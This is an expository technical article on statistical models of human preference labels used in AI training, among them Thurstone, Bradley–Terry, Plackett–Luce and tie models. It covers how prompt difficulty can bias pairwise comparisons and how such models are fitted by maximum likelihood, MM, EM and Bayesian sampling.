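# Statistical models of human preference labels for AI training, and whether prompt difficulty biases pairwise comparisons

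## From human judgements to latent scores

A preference label is a recorded human judgement that one output of an AI system is better than another, or a ranking of several outputs from best to worst. Companies that build large language models collect these labels because, for much of what the models do, nobody can write down the correct output in advance. Statisticians have methods for turning such choices into numerical scores. The scores are called latent because nobody observes them directly; they are the quantities that would account for the choices people made. The methods are about a century old. Psychologists used early versions to scale the heaviness of weights and the quality of handwriting, and a closely related method is still used to rate chess players.

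Language models complicate scoring because each output answers a particular request, and requests vary widely in difficulty. It is unclear whether a mediocre answer to a very hard question should score lower than a good answer to a trivial one, and labels may be less reliable for hard questions. These differences in difficulty may bias the results, depending on how the statistical model calculates scores from people's choices.

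### What annotators record

A prompt $x$ is a request to a language model, and a response $y$ is the text the model returns. Usually, an annotator (a contractor, a volunteer or a chatbot user) reads one prompt with two responses and picks the better response. This is a same-prompt comparison. In a cross-prompt comparison, the annotator compares responses to two different prompts. This is rarer, but the same mathematics applies.

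The main reason to collect comparisons is that judging a response is easier than writing one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models with human feedback, Nathan Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side. There is no correct poem, but most readers will like one more than the other.

The form of the question varies. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, lets them declare a tie. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way. Image generators often show several pictures and record which one the user picks. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these judgements to pairs for training, with each pair made up of the response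 the annotator chose and the one they rejected.

One use of the labels is to rank chatbots. Each chatbot is treated as a player and each label as the result of a match, so each chatbot needs only one score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite figures for Chatbot Arena of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. Another use is to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any response to any prompt, including prompts and responses no annotator has seen. Here each player is one response to one prompt and usually plays a single match, so $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ labels. Developers can also train the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the responses annotators chose relative to those they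 rejected.

### Utility plus noise

All the classical models grow out of one story. Each response has a latent utility $u(x, y)$, a number for how good it is. An annotator who looks at response A does not perceive $u_A$ exactly but $u_A + \varepsilon_A$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is random noise. She perceives $u_B + \varepsilon_B$ for response B, and she picks whichever perceived value is larger. The probability that she prefers A is therefore

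$$P(A \succ B) = P(u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B) = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < u_A - u_B).$$

To get a formula out of this, one has to choose a distribution for the noise.

The story comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which he published in 1927. He had noticed that an observer who compares the same two objects on different occasions does not always give the same answer, and he concluded that the inner reaction to an object fluctuates around a typical value. He gave the fluctuations a normal distribution, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that may differ from object to object and a correlation $r$ between the two fluctuations in one judgement. In modern notation his law is

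$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms.

The correlation has a plain meaning. An annotator in a generous mood overrates both specimens, which makes $r$ positive, and the part of the noise that the two share has no effect on which one wins. Contrast works the other way: next to an unusually fine specimen, an ordinary one looks worse than it would alone, and $r$ turns negative. Thurstone saw that nobody could estimate the law in full generality, because a separate correlation for every pair adds one unknown for every observation. If $r$ is the same throughout, five specimens are the fewest that will do (ten pairs, nine unknowns). His simplest version, which he called Case V, sets $r$ to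 zero and makes all the standard deviations equal. It is the version people now usually mean by the Thurstone model, or Thurstone–Mosteller model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Inverting the formula converts a percentage into a distance. If 76% of judgements favour A, the matching point on the normal curve is about 0.71 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a distance between A and B of about one unit of noise.

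Now replace the normal noise with noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with distribution function $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $\pi_A = e^{u_A}$ and $\pi_B = e^{u_B}$. The perceived value of A then has distribution function $\exp(-\pi_A e^{-t})$, and likewise for B. To find the probability that A wins, take each value $t$ that A might have, multiply its density by the probability that B falls below it, and add up:

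$$P(A \succ B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\pi_B e^{-t}} \, \pi_A e^{-t} e^{-\pi_A e^{-t}} \, dt = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. The last expression is the logistic function of the utility gap, usually written $\sigma(u_A - u_B)$. From here on, $\sigma$ followed by a bracket means this function, not a standard deviation. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

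One rationale for assuming that noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which Hamilton and colleagues credit to Thompson and Singh (1967), treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the mind averages the stimuli, the sensation is approximately normal and the Thurstone model follows. If it registers only the strongest, the sensation follows an extreme-value distribution, which is the Gumbel for most familiar kinds of stimulus. Few people probably choose between the models for this reason. The logistic function has a simple closed form and the normal one does not, and the two models usually give very similar results once fitted.

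Suppose three responses to the same prompt have utilities $u_A = 1.0$, $u_B = 0.2$ and $u_C = -0.5$. The gap between A and B is 0.8, so Bradley–Terry gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$ that A is preferred to B. The gap between A and C is 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that A is preferred to C. Thurstone's model, with normal noise of the same variance as the Gumbel noise, gives 0.67 and 0.80 for the same two comparisons.

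Matching the variances matters in that comparison. The same gap of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.71 if the normal noise on each response has standard deviation 1, and 0.79 if the difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation 1, which is the convention Sun and colleagues use. A utility of 1.0 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the noise. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding ten to all three utilities leaves every probability unchanged. Labels of this kind can reveal only the gaps between utilities, measured in units of noise.

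### Rankings, and what Luce assumed

When an annotator ranks several responses, the same story applies with more terms. She perceives a noisy value for each and sorts them. With Gumbel noise the probability of a complete ranking has a simple form, the Plackett–Luce model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j} + e^{u_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{u_K}}.$$

The annotator picks the best of all $K$ responses, sets it aside, picks the best of the remaining $K-1$, and so on. Each factor is the probability of one of these choices.

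Sorting noisy values once gives the same probabilities as making a fresh choice at every stage. This follows from a change of variable, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses in its appendix.

If $\varepsilon$ is Gumbel noise, then $e^{-\varepsilon}$ follows an exponential distribution, the distribution of waiting times for events that occur at a constant rate. So $e^{-(u + \varepsilon)}$ is a waiting time with rate $e^{u}$, and the response with the largest perceived value has the shortest wait. The probability that a given response has the shortest wait is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so when the first wait ends, the time left in each of the others has the same distribution as if that wait had just begun. Second place is therefore decided in the same way among the remaining responses.

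For the three responses above, the exponentials of the utilities are 2.72, 1.22 and 0.61, which add up to 4.55. A comes first with probability 2.72/4.55 = 0.598. B then beats C with probability 1.22/1.83 = 0.668, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.598 × 0.668 = 0.40. The six possible orders have the following probabilities.

| Order, best to worst | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.400 |
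| B, A, C | 0.220 |
| A, C, B | 0.198 |
| C, A, B | 0.092 |
| B, C, A | 0.049 |
| C, B, A | 0.041 |

The probabilities in the three rows that rank A above B sum to 0.69, the same as the Bradley–Terry probability. The two models give the same probabilities wherever both apply. If a user only picks a favourite from several images, the probability of that choice is the first factor of the product.

The agreement reflects an assumption that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability of choosing option $i$ from a full set $T$, and let $S$ be a smaller set that contains $i$. Luce's Choice Axiom requires that

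$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}.$$

Under this axiom, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. The odds of A over B are 2.23 to 1 whether or not C is in the set. Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive number $\pi_i$ and people choose it with probability $\pi_i$ divided by the sum of these numbers over the set. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) cites a result John Yellott proved in 1977: if the perceived values are independent and their distributions are identical except for their means, Thurstone's account yields this model, Plackett–Luce, if and only if those distributions are Gumbel.

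The assumption that noise is independent across options is the weak point. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a puzzle from the economist Daniel McFadden. Suppose that half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between car and red bus at one to one. Because the blue bus is just as attractive as the red one, the predicted share of drivers falls from a half to a third, though nobody has a new reason to stop driving. The prediction is wrong because a commuter who happens to like one bus will also like the other, so the noise in the two is not independent.

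Language model responses can raise the red bus/blue bus problem, since two samples from one model often differ by only a few words. If a near-copy of A is added to a choice between A and B, Plackett–Luce lowers B's chance of coming first from 0.31 to 0.18. Yet an annotator who preferred B to A would presumably still prefer it to two versions of A. Showing only two responses at a time avoids this problem, which is a modest argument for collecting pairs.

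### Ties

Continuous noise never makes two perceived values exactly equal, so none of the formulas so far allows for an annotator who finds two responses equally good. Analysts can discard tied labels or break the ties at random, but then the model cannot predict how often ties will occur. Henderson (2022), in *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties*, surveys the alternatives and develops one of his own.

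The simplest repair, due to Roger Davidson in 1970, gives the tie a share of its own:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}}{\pi_A + \pi_B + \nu\sqrt{\pi_A \pi_B}},$$

where $\nu$ sets how readily annotators declare ties, and the win probabilities keep $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ as numerators over the same denominator. With $\nu = 0.5$ and the utilities of the example, A wins 56% of comparisons, B wins 25% and 19% are ties. The odds of A over B among decided comparisons are still 2.23 to 1.

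Another approach, closer to the idea of noisy perception, assumes that the annotator declares a tie whenever the two perceived values are within $\delta$ of each other. With Gumbel noise, A wins with probability $\sigma(u_A - u_B - \delta)$ and B with probability $\sigma(u_B - u_A - \delta)$. Setting $\delta = 0.4$ gives 60% for A, 23% for B and 17% for ties.

Henderson replaces the alarm clocks with coins. Each response has a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$, and the responses rank in order of how few flips they need to get a first head. Flips come in whole numbers, so ties happen naturally. For two responses,

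$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\theta_A(1 - \theta_B)}{1 - (1 - \theta_A)(1 - \theta_B)}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\theta_A\theta_B}{1 - (1 - \theta_A)(1 - \theta_B)}.$$

With $\theta_A = 0.4$ and $\theta_B = 0.2$, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 23% and the remaining 15% are ties. As the coins' chances of heads shrink toward zero in the same ratio, ties vanish and the model approaches Plackett–Luce. The model extends easily to whole rankings, including those with ties. Ten items have about 3.6 million strict orders, but over 102 million when ties are allowed.

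In the coin model, prompt difficulty can affect how often two responses tie. Halving both chances of heads, from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.1, lowers the share of ties from 15% to 7%, so two strong responses tie more often than two weak ones. Davidson's formula and the threshold rule don't have this property, because multiplying both $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ by the same factor changes nothing in Davidson's formula, and the threshold rule depends only on the utility gap. For chatbots, the coin model's behaviour seems backwards, if anything, since two failed answers are a natural reason to call a tie.

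### Where the noise comes from

The noise can represent two different things, and the same formula fits both. Each annotator may be consistent but differ from the others, or they may all share one standard and apply it inconsistently.

Sun and colleagues worked out the version in which annotators differ, because earlier work on language models had used the Bradley–Terry formula without stating its assumptions. They assume that every response to a prompt has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the larger total, so the only randomness is in which annotator is chosen. They also assume that, across annotators, the difference between the biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for all prompts and responses. Together, these assumptions give the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing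 the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's model.

With three responses, all the pairwise bias differences can be logistic, even though the difference between the first and the third must equal the sum of the two differences in between. A sum of independent logistic variables is not logistic, but these two differences are not independent because both include the second response's bias. Sun and colleagues point out that independent Gumbel biases with a common scale satisfy all the requirements.

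They also note that the model is the same if the scores are fixed and the randomness is in the contest itself. Under this reading, a single annotator is inconsistent, which is where Thurstone started. He argued that when one observer judges the same pair many times, normal noise is not an assumption, because one can define the scale so that the fluctuations are normal. It becomes an assumption when a group of people each judge once, but Thurstone thought it safe unless the group contains factions that favour or dislike certain features of what they are judging.

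If the 0.69 reflects differences between annotators, 69% of them prefer A, and the other 31% are reporting their taste correctly. If it reflects erratic labeling by each annotator, all of them would rank A higher on reflection, and 31% of the labels are mistakes. Repeated labels can distinguish these two readings. Two different people labeling the same pair disagree with probability $2 \times 0.69 \times 0.31$, or about 43%, on either reading. But one person who labels it twice, far enough apart to forget her first answer, should never contradict herself on the first reading and should do so about 43% of the time on the second. The readings can't be distinguished in a dataset with only one label per pair.

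Erratic judgement fits the formula only if the errors are independent from one occasion to the next and equally large for everyone. Differences of taste fit only if an annotator's bias towards one response is unrelated to her bias towards another. This is unlikely if she dislikes long answers, because she would then be biased against every long response. The formula can also fail when annotators fall into groups with distinct tastes. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* points out that, with normal noise, averaging the model over several types of annotator need not produce a model of the same form.

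A small example with logistic noise shows the size of the effect. Suppose half the annotators score A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, while the other half see no difference among the three. The pooled share is then 69% for A over B and 69% for B over C. Bradley–Terry implies from these shares that 83% would prefer A over C. The true pooled share is 74%, because the indifferent half choose A only 50% of the time, however large a gap the other half see between A and C.

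### When no single score fits

If each response has a single score, and A scores above B and B above C, then A must also score above C. A single score therefore cannot represent intransitive preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and this is the main way it can fail.

Some cycles are harmless. If each comparison has fresh noise, a cycle can occur by chance even when the utilities have a clear order. In the running example, the chance of "A over B, B over C, C over A" is $0.69 \times 0.668 \times 0.182$, or about 8.4%, and the chance of the opposite cycle is the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two directions of a cycle are equally probable for any three items, and Hamilton and colleagues list this among the conditions that characterise the model. An imbalance that persists as labels accumulate is therefore evidence against the model.

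Imbalances can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses equal scores, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of the actual two thirds.

How much this matters for language models is in dispute. Lambert is skeptical of the idea of a single utility. The classical theorem that justifies one, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947, requires preferences to be transitive, among other conditions. He argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for human feedback, because preferences drift, depend on framing, mix many qualities, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. Sun and colleagues acknowledge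 the objection, citing 2023 work by Rémi Munos and others, but they try to establish when the model would be right rather than collect cases where it goes wrong. Typical training data cannot settle the dispute, because when each response appears in only one comparison, no three responses are compared with one another and cycles cannot be observed.

### Three meanings of "prompt difficulty"

A prompt that asks for a proof of a difficult theorem could be called hard for at least three reasons, which affect different parts of the model. The responses may all be bad, an annotator may be unable to follow them and so pick almost at random, or she may reliably pick a more fluent but incorrect proof.

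When every answer is worse, the prompt has a low baseline. Split the utility of a response into a part $m(x)$ that all responses to the prompt share and a part $v(x, y)$ that belongs to the response:

$$u(x, y) = m(x) + v(x, y).$$

A hard prompt in this sense has a low $m(x)$. Educational testing uses difficulty the same way. In the Rasch model, which Hamilton and colleagues relate to Bradley–Terry, a candidate passes a test with probability $\sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$. The difficulty value is the same for all candidates, so a harder test lowers everyone's chance of passing. Sun and colleagues similarly give each prompt its own average utility across responses.

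When the better answer is harder to pick out, the prompt has low label sensitivity. The utilities may be as far apart as ever, but the gap shows only faintly in the labels:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x)\,[u(x, A) - u(x, B)]\big).$$

The running example gives 0.69 with $s(x) = 1$, 0.55 with $s(x) = 0.25$, and 0.5 with $s(x) = 0$, where the labels are random. Sun and colleagues use a similar factor for annotator ability, but theirs does not vary with the prompt. Low sensitivity means more mistakes if the noise comes from erratic annotators, and more divided opinion if it comes from differences in taste.

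Low sensitivity and a small utility gap cannot be told apart from the labels on one pair, because the probability depends only on their product. For example, if a language model fails a hard prompt in much the same way every time, its responses will have nearly equal utilities, and the labels will look random even if the annotators are competent.

Misled judges need a further term. Suppose something other than quality, such as length or a confident tone, pushes annotators towards one response by an amount $d$:

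$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x)\,[u(x, A) - u(x, B)] + d(x, A, B)\big).$$

If B is the smoother answer and $d = -1.2$, the probability that annotators prefer A falls from 0.69 to 0.40, and the majority is now wrong. Collecting more labels only makes this wrong ranking look more certain, whereas it helps when sensitivity is low, since even a 55% majority becomes clear with enough votes. Sun and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis of annotation errors by assuming that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more often as the utility gap grows. Lambert warns that systematic biases in the labels pass directly into the models trained on them.

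## Fitting the classical models, by maximum likelihood and by latent-variable augmentation

The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce formulas turn utilities into probabilities of labels. Fitting estimates the utilities from the observed labels. With three responses, this takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, ten times for each pair. They prefer A to B 7 times, B to C 6 times and A to C 8 times. That gives A 15 wins, B 9 and C 6.

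### The likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels, read as a function of the unknown utilities. Maximum likelihood chooses the utilities that make it largest. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of labels that favour response $i$ over response $j$, $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ the number of comparisons between the two, and $W_i$ the total number of comparisons that $i$ won. If the labels are independent, the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood is

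$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \sum_i W_i u_i - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \log(\pi_i + \pi_j),$$

where $\pi_i = e^{u_i}$ is the strength of response $i$.

In the second form the labels appear only as win totals. Suppose annotators had instead preferred A to B 8 times, B to C 7 times and A to C 7 times. The totals would still be 15, 9 and 6, so the estimates would be identical, although these labels fit the model less well. Setting the slope of $\ell$ to zero gives a condition with a simple meaning:

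$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij} \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

At the best-fitting strengths, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually had.

For rankings, each choice of "best of those left" adds one term. If ranking $r$ puts $K_r$ responses in the order $r_1, r_2, \dots$, the Plackett–Luce log-likelihood is

$$\ell(u) = \sum_r \sum_{j=1}^{K_r - 1} \left[ u_{r_j} - \log \sum_{s \ge j} \pi_{r_s} \right].$$

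Many analysts break each ranking into pairs instead and fit Bradley–Terry to those. The pairs are not independent, since anyone who ranks A over B and B over C has also ranked A over C. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a review of the statistical theory, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) still consider this estimator usable, but note that it relies on a model known to be wrong.

They also point out that most of the theory assumes the choice of which items to compare does not depend on the items' utilities. That assumption would fail if annotators could skip comparisons and tended to skip the close ones.

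### Ford's condition

Labels provide information only about the differences between utilities, so analysts have to fix the zero point by setting one utility to zero or making all of them sum to zero.

Fixing one zero point is enough only if the comparisons connect all the responses. If nobody compared responses in one group with responses in another, each group has its own free zero point, and no amount of labelling within the groups will show which group is better. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt's responses form a separate group.

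Connection alone does not guarantee finite estimates. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, doubling its strength would always have raised the likelihood, so no finite estimate would have maximized it. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist exactly when a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, and *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) builds on this condition. The example satisfies it because every response beat each of the others at least twice.

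Real data often violate the condition. Hunter fitted the Plackett–Luce model to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in which 87 drivers took part in 36 races. He had to drop four drivers because they finished last in every race they entered.

Fang and colleagues review results showing that, when comparisons among $n$ items are chosen at random, estimates become accurate for all items at once if each item meets on the order of $\log n$ opponents, or about 7 for a thousand items. Chatbot rankings easily meet this condition. The usual data for a reward model do not, because each response appears in only one comparison. Within each pair, the winner's estimated utility goes to infinity, and no comparison links one pair to another.

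### Hunter's update

The condition on win totals has no closed-form solution, but rearranging it suggests an iteration:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} \dfrac{n_{ij}}{\pi_i + \pi_j}}.$$

The numerator is the number of wins. The denominator is the number of comparisons, each weighted by one over the combined strength of the two contestants, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more.

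All strengths start at 1, so each response has a denominator of $10/2 + 10/2 = 10$, and the first pass gives strengths of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. On the second pass, A's denominator is $10/(1.5 + 0.9) + 10/(1.5 + 0.6) = 8.93$, and its strength rises to $15/8.93 = 1.68$. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the table shows the strengths rescaled to sum to 3 after each pass.

| Pass | A | B | C |
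| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Limit | 1.79 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

The limiting strengths correspond to utility gaps of 0.89 between A and B and 0.44 between B and C. They predict 7.1 wins for A over B, 6.1 for B over C and 7.9 for A over C, compared with the observed 7, 6 and 8.

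The iteration goes back to Zermelo's work on chess. Hunter's contribution was to place it in a general family, called MM for minorization–maximization, and to derive matching algorithms for ties, home advantage and rankings. The awkward part of the log-likelihood is $-\log(\pi_i + \pi_j)$, which ties two strengths together. The logarithm is concave, so for any positive $x$ and $y$

$$-\log x \ge 1 - \log y - \frac{x}{y},$$

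with equality when $x = y$. Take $x$ to be the unknown sum $\pi_i + \pi_j$ and $y$ its current value. The right-hand side then gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood that touches it at the current strengths and treats each strength separately. Maximizing the bound gives the update. Since the bound lies below the log-likelihood everywhere else, each pass must raise the likelihood or leave it where it was, and under Ford's condition the passes converge to the unique best estimate from any starting point.

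The version for rankings has the same form. The numerator is the number of rankings in which the item did not come last. The denominator is a sum over every choice at which the item was still available, and each term is one divided by the total strength of the items available at that choice.

In the example, each pass roughly halves the remaining error, which is respectable but not fast. The algorithm converges at essentially the same rate as gradient descent, according to *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019). The usual alternative, Newton–Raphson, takes fewer steps, but each requires more computation because it uses second derivatives and inverts a matrix. On the NASCAR data, Hunter's algorithm took 26 passes and 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Newton–Raphson did not work properly when he ran it without a safeguard, and a safeguarded version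 took 10 steps and 14.45 million operations. He warns that 26 passes is unusually few and that several hundred are common.

Analysts can also fit Bradley–Terry with ordinary logistic regression software, because the model is a logistic regression in which each comparison is coded +1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for all others.

A still quicker method, RankCentrality, replaces the iteration with a random walk. Fang and colleagues describe a walk that moves from one item to another with probability proportional to the share of comparisons between the two that the other item won. The long-run fraction of time spent on each item estimates its strength. For the three responses, this gives 1.79, 0.74 and 0.47, the same as maximum likelihood to two decimals.

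### Waiting times as extra variables

Maximum likelihood gives one set of utilities, whereas a Bayesian analysis gives a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible every set of utilities is given the labels. The posterior is proportional to a prior distribution over utilities multiplied by the likelihood. It has no convenient formula here, so statisticians draw samples from it. Earlier samplers for these models relied on hand-tuned proposals. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (Caron and Doucet, 2010) adds unobserved variables to the model so that every sampling step is a draw from a standard distribution.

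Their variables come from the waiting-time account of the model, in which each response $i$ has an exponential waiting time with rate $\pi_i$ and the response with the shorter wait wins. When A meets B, the wait until the winner appears is exponential with rate $\pi_A + \pi_B$, whichever of them wins. The total of these waits over the $n_{AB}$ comparisons, $z_{AB}$, follows a gamma distribution with shape $n_{AB}$ and rate $\pi_A + \pi_B$. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, which here is $n_{AB}/(\pi_A + \pi_B)$.

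Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, who use the same device, show in one line why it helps. For a single comparison that A wins,

$$\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B} = \int_0^\infty \pi_A \, e^{-z\pi_A} \, e^{-z\pi_B} \, dz.$$

On the left the two strengths share a denominator. On the right, once $z$ has a value, the expression splits into one factor for A and one for B. If the prior on each strength is also a gamma distribution, with shape $a$ and rate $b$, then each strength has a gamma distribution given the waiting times. The sampler alternates two steps:

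1. For each compared pair, draw $z_{ij}$ from a gamma distribution with shape $n_{ij}$ and rate $\pi_i + \pi_j$.
2. For each response, draw $\pi_i$ from a gamma distribution with shape $a + W_i$ and rate $b + \sum_j z_{ij}$.

With $a = b = 1$, all strengths starting at 1, and ten comparisons per pair, each $z$ comes from a gamma distribution with shape 10 and rate 2, whose mean is 5. Suppose the draws are 5.6 for A and B, 4.1 for B and C, and 5.2 for A and C. A's new strength comes from a gamma distribution with shape $1 + 15 = 16$ and rate $1 + 5.6 + 5.2 = 11.8$, with mean 1.36. The corresponding means are 0.93 for B and 0.68 for C. The sampler draws three strengths from these distributions, uses them to draw new values of $z$, and repeats both steps for several thousand rounds. The strengths drawn after the first few hundred or so rounds are a sample from the posterior.

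Replacing the random draws by averages and peaks turns the sampler into an EM algorithm (expectation–maximization), a standard method for finding a single best estimate in a model with unobserved variables. The expected value of $z_{ij}$ is $n_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$, and a gamma distribution peaks at its shape minus one, divided by its rate. So

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{a - 1 + W_i}{b + \sum_{j \neq i} \dfrac{n_{ij}}{\pi_i + \pi_j}}.$$

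Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which amounts to a flat prior on the strengths, gives Hunter's update. If all strengths start equal, each expected waiting time is 5, and A's strength becomes $15/(5 + 5) = 1.5$.

Caron and Doucet kept only the total waiting time for each pair, rather than the waiting time of every response in every comparison, because such algorithms are slower when they carry more unobserved information. This also reduces the number of draws. The 130 models that Sun and colleagues cite for Chatbot Arena form at most 8,385 pairs, so one round needs at most 8,385 waiting-time draws for 1.7 million comparisons. Rankings need more draws because each choice within each ranking requires its own exponential draw.

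The labels do not determine the overall scale of the strengths, and this slows the algorithms down. When the EM iteration includes a prior, only the prior determines the scale, and Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, prove that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior flattens. The sampler also drifts in scale. Caron and Doucet fix this by redrawing the total strength from its prior after each round, which is unnecessary if only the ratios of strengths matter.

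### Normal noise

For Thurstone's model the natural extra variable is the perceived gap itself. James Albert and Siddhartha Chib published this approach in 1993 for probit regression, the general form of a yes-or-no model with normal noise. Measure utility in units of the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. Each label then has an unobserved gap

$$z = u_A - u_B + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, 1),$$

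and the annotator picks A when $z$ is positive. Given the current utilities, the sampler draws a $z$ for every label from the normal distribution centred on $u_A - u_B$, restricted to positive values if the annotator chose A and to negative values if she chose B. Given all the $z$ values, the problem is an ordinary linear regression of gaps on the +1 and −1 entries, and with a normal prior the utilities have a normal distribution that is easy to sample.

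With ten comparisons per pair, a flat prior and utilities that sum to zero, the regression estimates a response's utility as the sum of its gaps divided by 30, where gaps that favour the response are positive and the others are negative. If the utilities start equal, the size of each gap averages 0.80, the mean of a standard normal variable restricted to positive values. A has 15 wins and 5 losses, so its gaps sum to about $(15 - 5) \times 0.80 = 8.0$ and its utility moves to about 0.27. B moves to −0.05 and C to −0.21. The maximum-likelihood values under normal noise are 0.45, −0.09 and −0.36 for A, B and C.

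This approach helps more with rankings. Under normal noise, the probability of a full ranking of $K$ responses is an integral in $K - 1$ dimensions with no closed form, so even the likelihood is hard to compute. Grace Yao and Ulf Böckenholt avoided the integral in 1999 with a sampler that gives every response in every ranking a perceived value. It redraws these values one at a time, each from a normal distribution restricted to the range between the values of the responses ranked just above and just below. Given the perceived values, the sampler updates the average utilities by regression, as before.

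It can also estimate the correlations in the noise, at least as far as they affect differences between responses. Two nearly identical responses could then share most of their noise, which would remove the red bus/blue bus problem in Plackett–Luce. However, this approach requires one restricted draw for every label, or for every position in every ranking, whereas Caron and Doucet's method needs one draw per pair.

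### Pólya–Gamma variables

Bradley–Terry with normal priors on the utilities falls between these two methods. Its noise is logistic, so the Albert–Chib regression does not apply directly, and Caron and Doucet's simple draws depend on gamma priors. Nicholas Polson, James Scott and Jesse Windle filled the gap in 2013 with a new family of distributions, which they named Pólya–Gamma. Write $\psi = u_A - u_B$ for the utility gap, $w$ for A's wins over B and $n$ for their comparisons. Then

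$$\frac{(e^{\psi})^{w}}{(1 + e^{\psi})^{n}} = 2^{-n} e^{(w - n/2)\psi} \int_0^\infty e^{-\omega \psi^2 / 2} \, p(\omega) \, d\omega,$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the density of a Pólya–Gamma variable with parameters $n$ and 0. The left side is the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the labels on this pair. On the right, once $\omega$ has a value, the exponent is quadratic in $\psi$, exactly as it would be for a normal measurement. The labels on the pair act like one reading of the utility gap, equal to $(w - n/2)/\omega$ with variance $1/\omega$. The sampler draws $\omega$ for each pair given the current gap, then draws all the utilities together by weighted regression.

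When the current gap is zero, $\omega$ averages $n/4$, which is 2.5 in the example. A's 7 wins in 10 comparisons with B then count as a reading of $2/2.5 = 0.8$ with variance 0.4. With every $\omega$ set to its average, regression on the three readings gives utilities of 0.67, −0.13 and −0.53, already close to the maximum-likelihood values of 0.74, −0.15 and −0.59.

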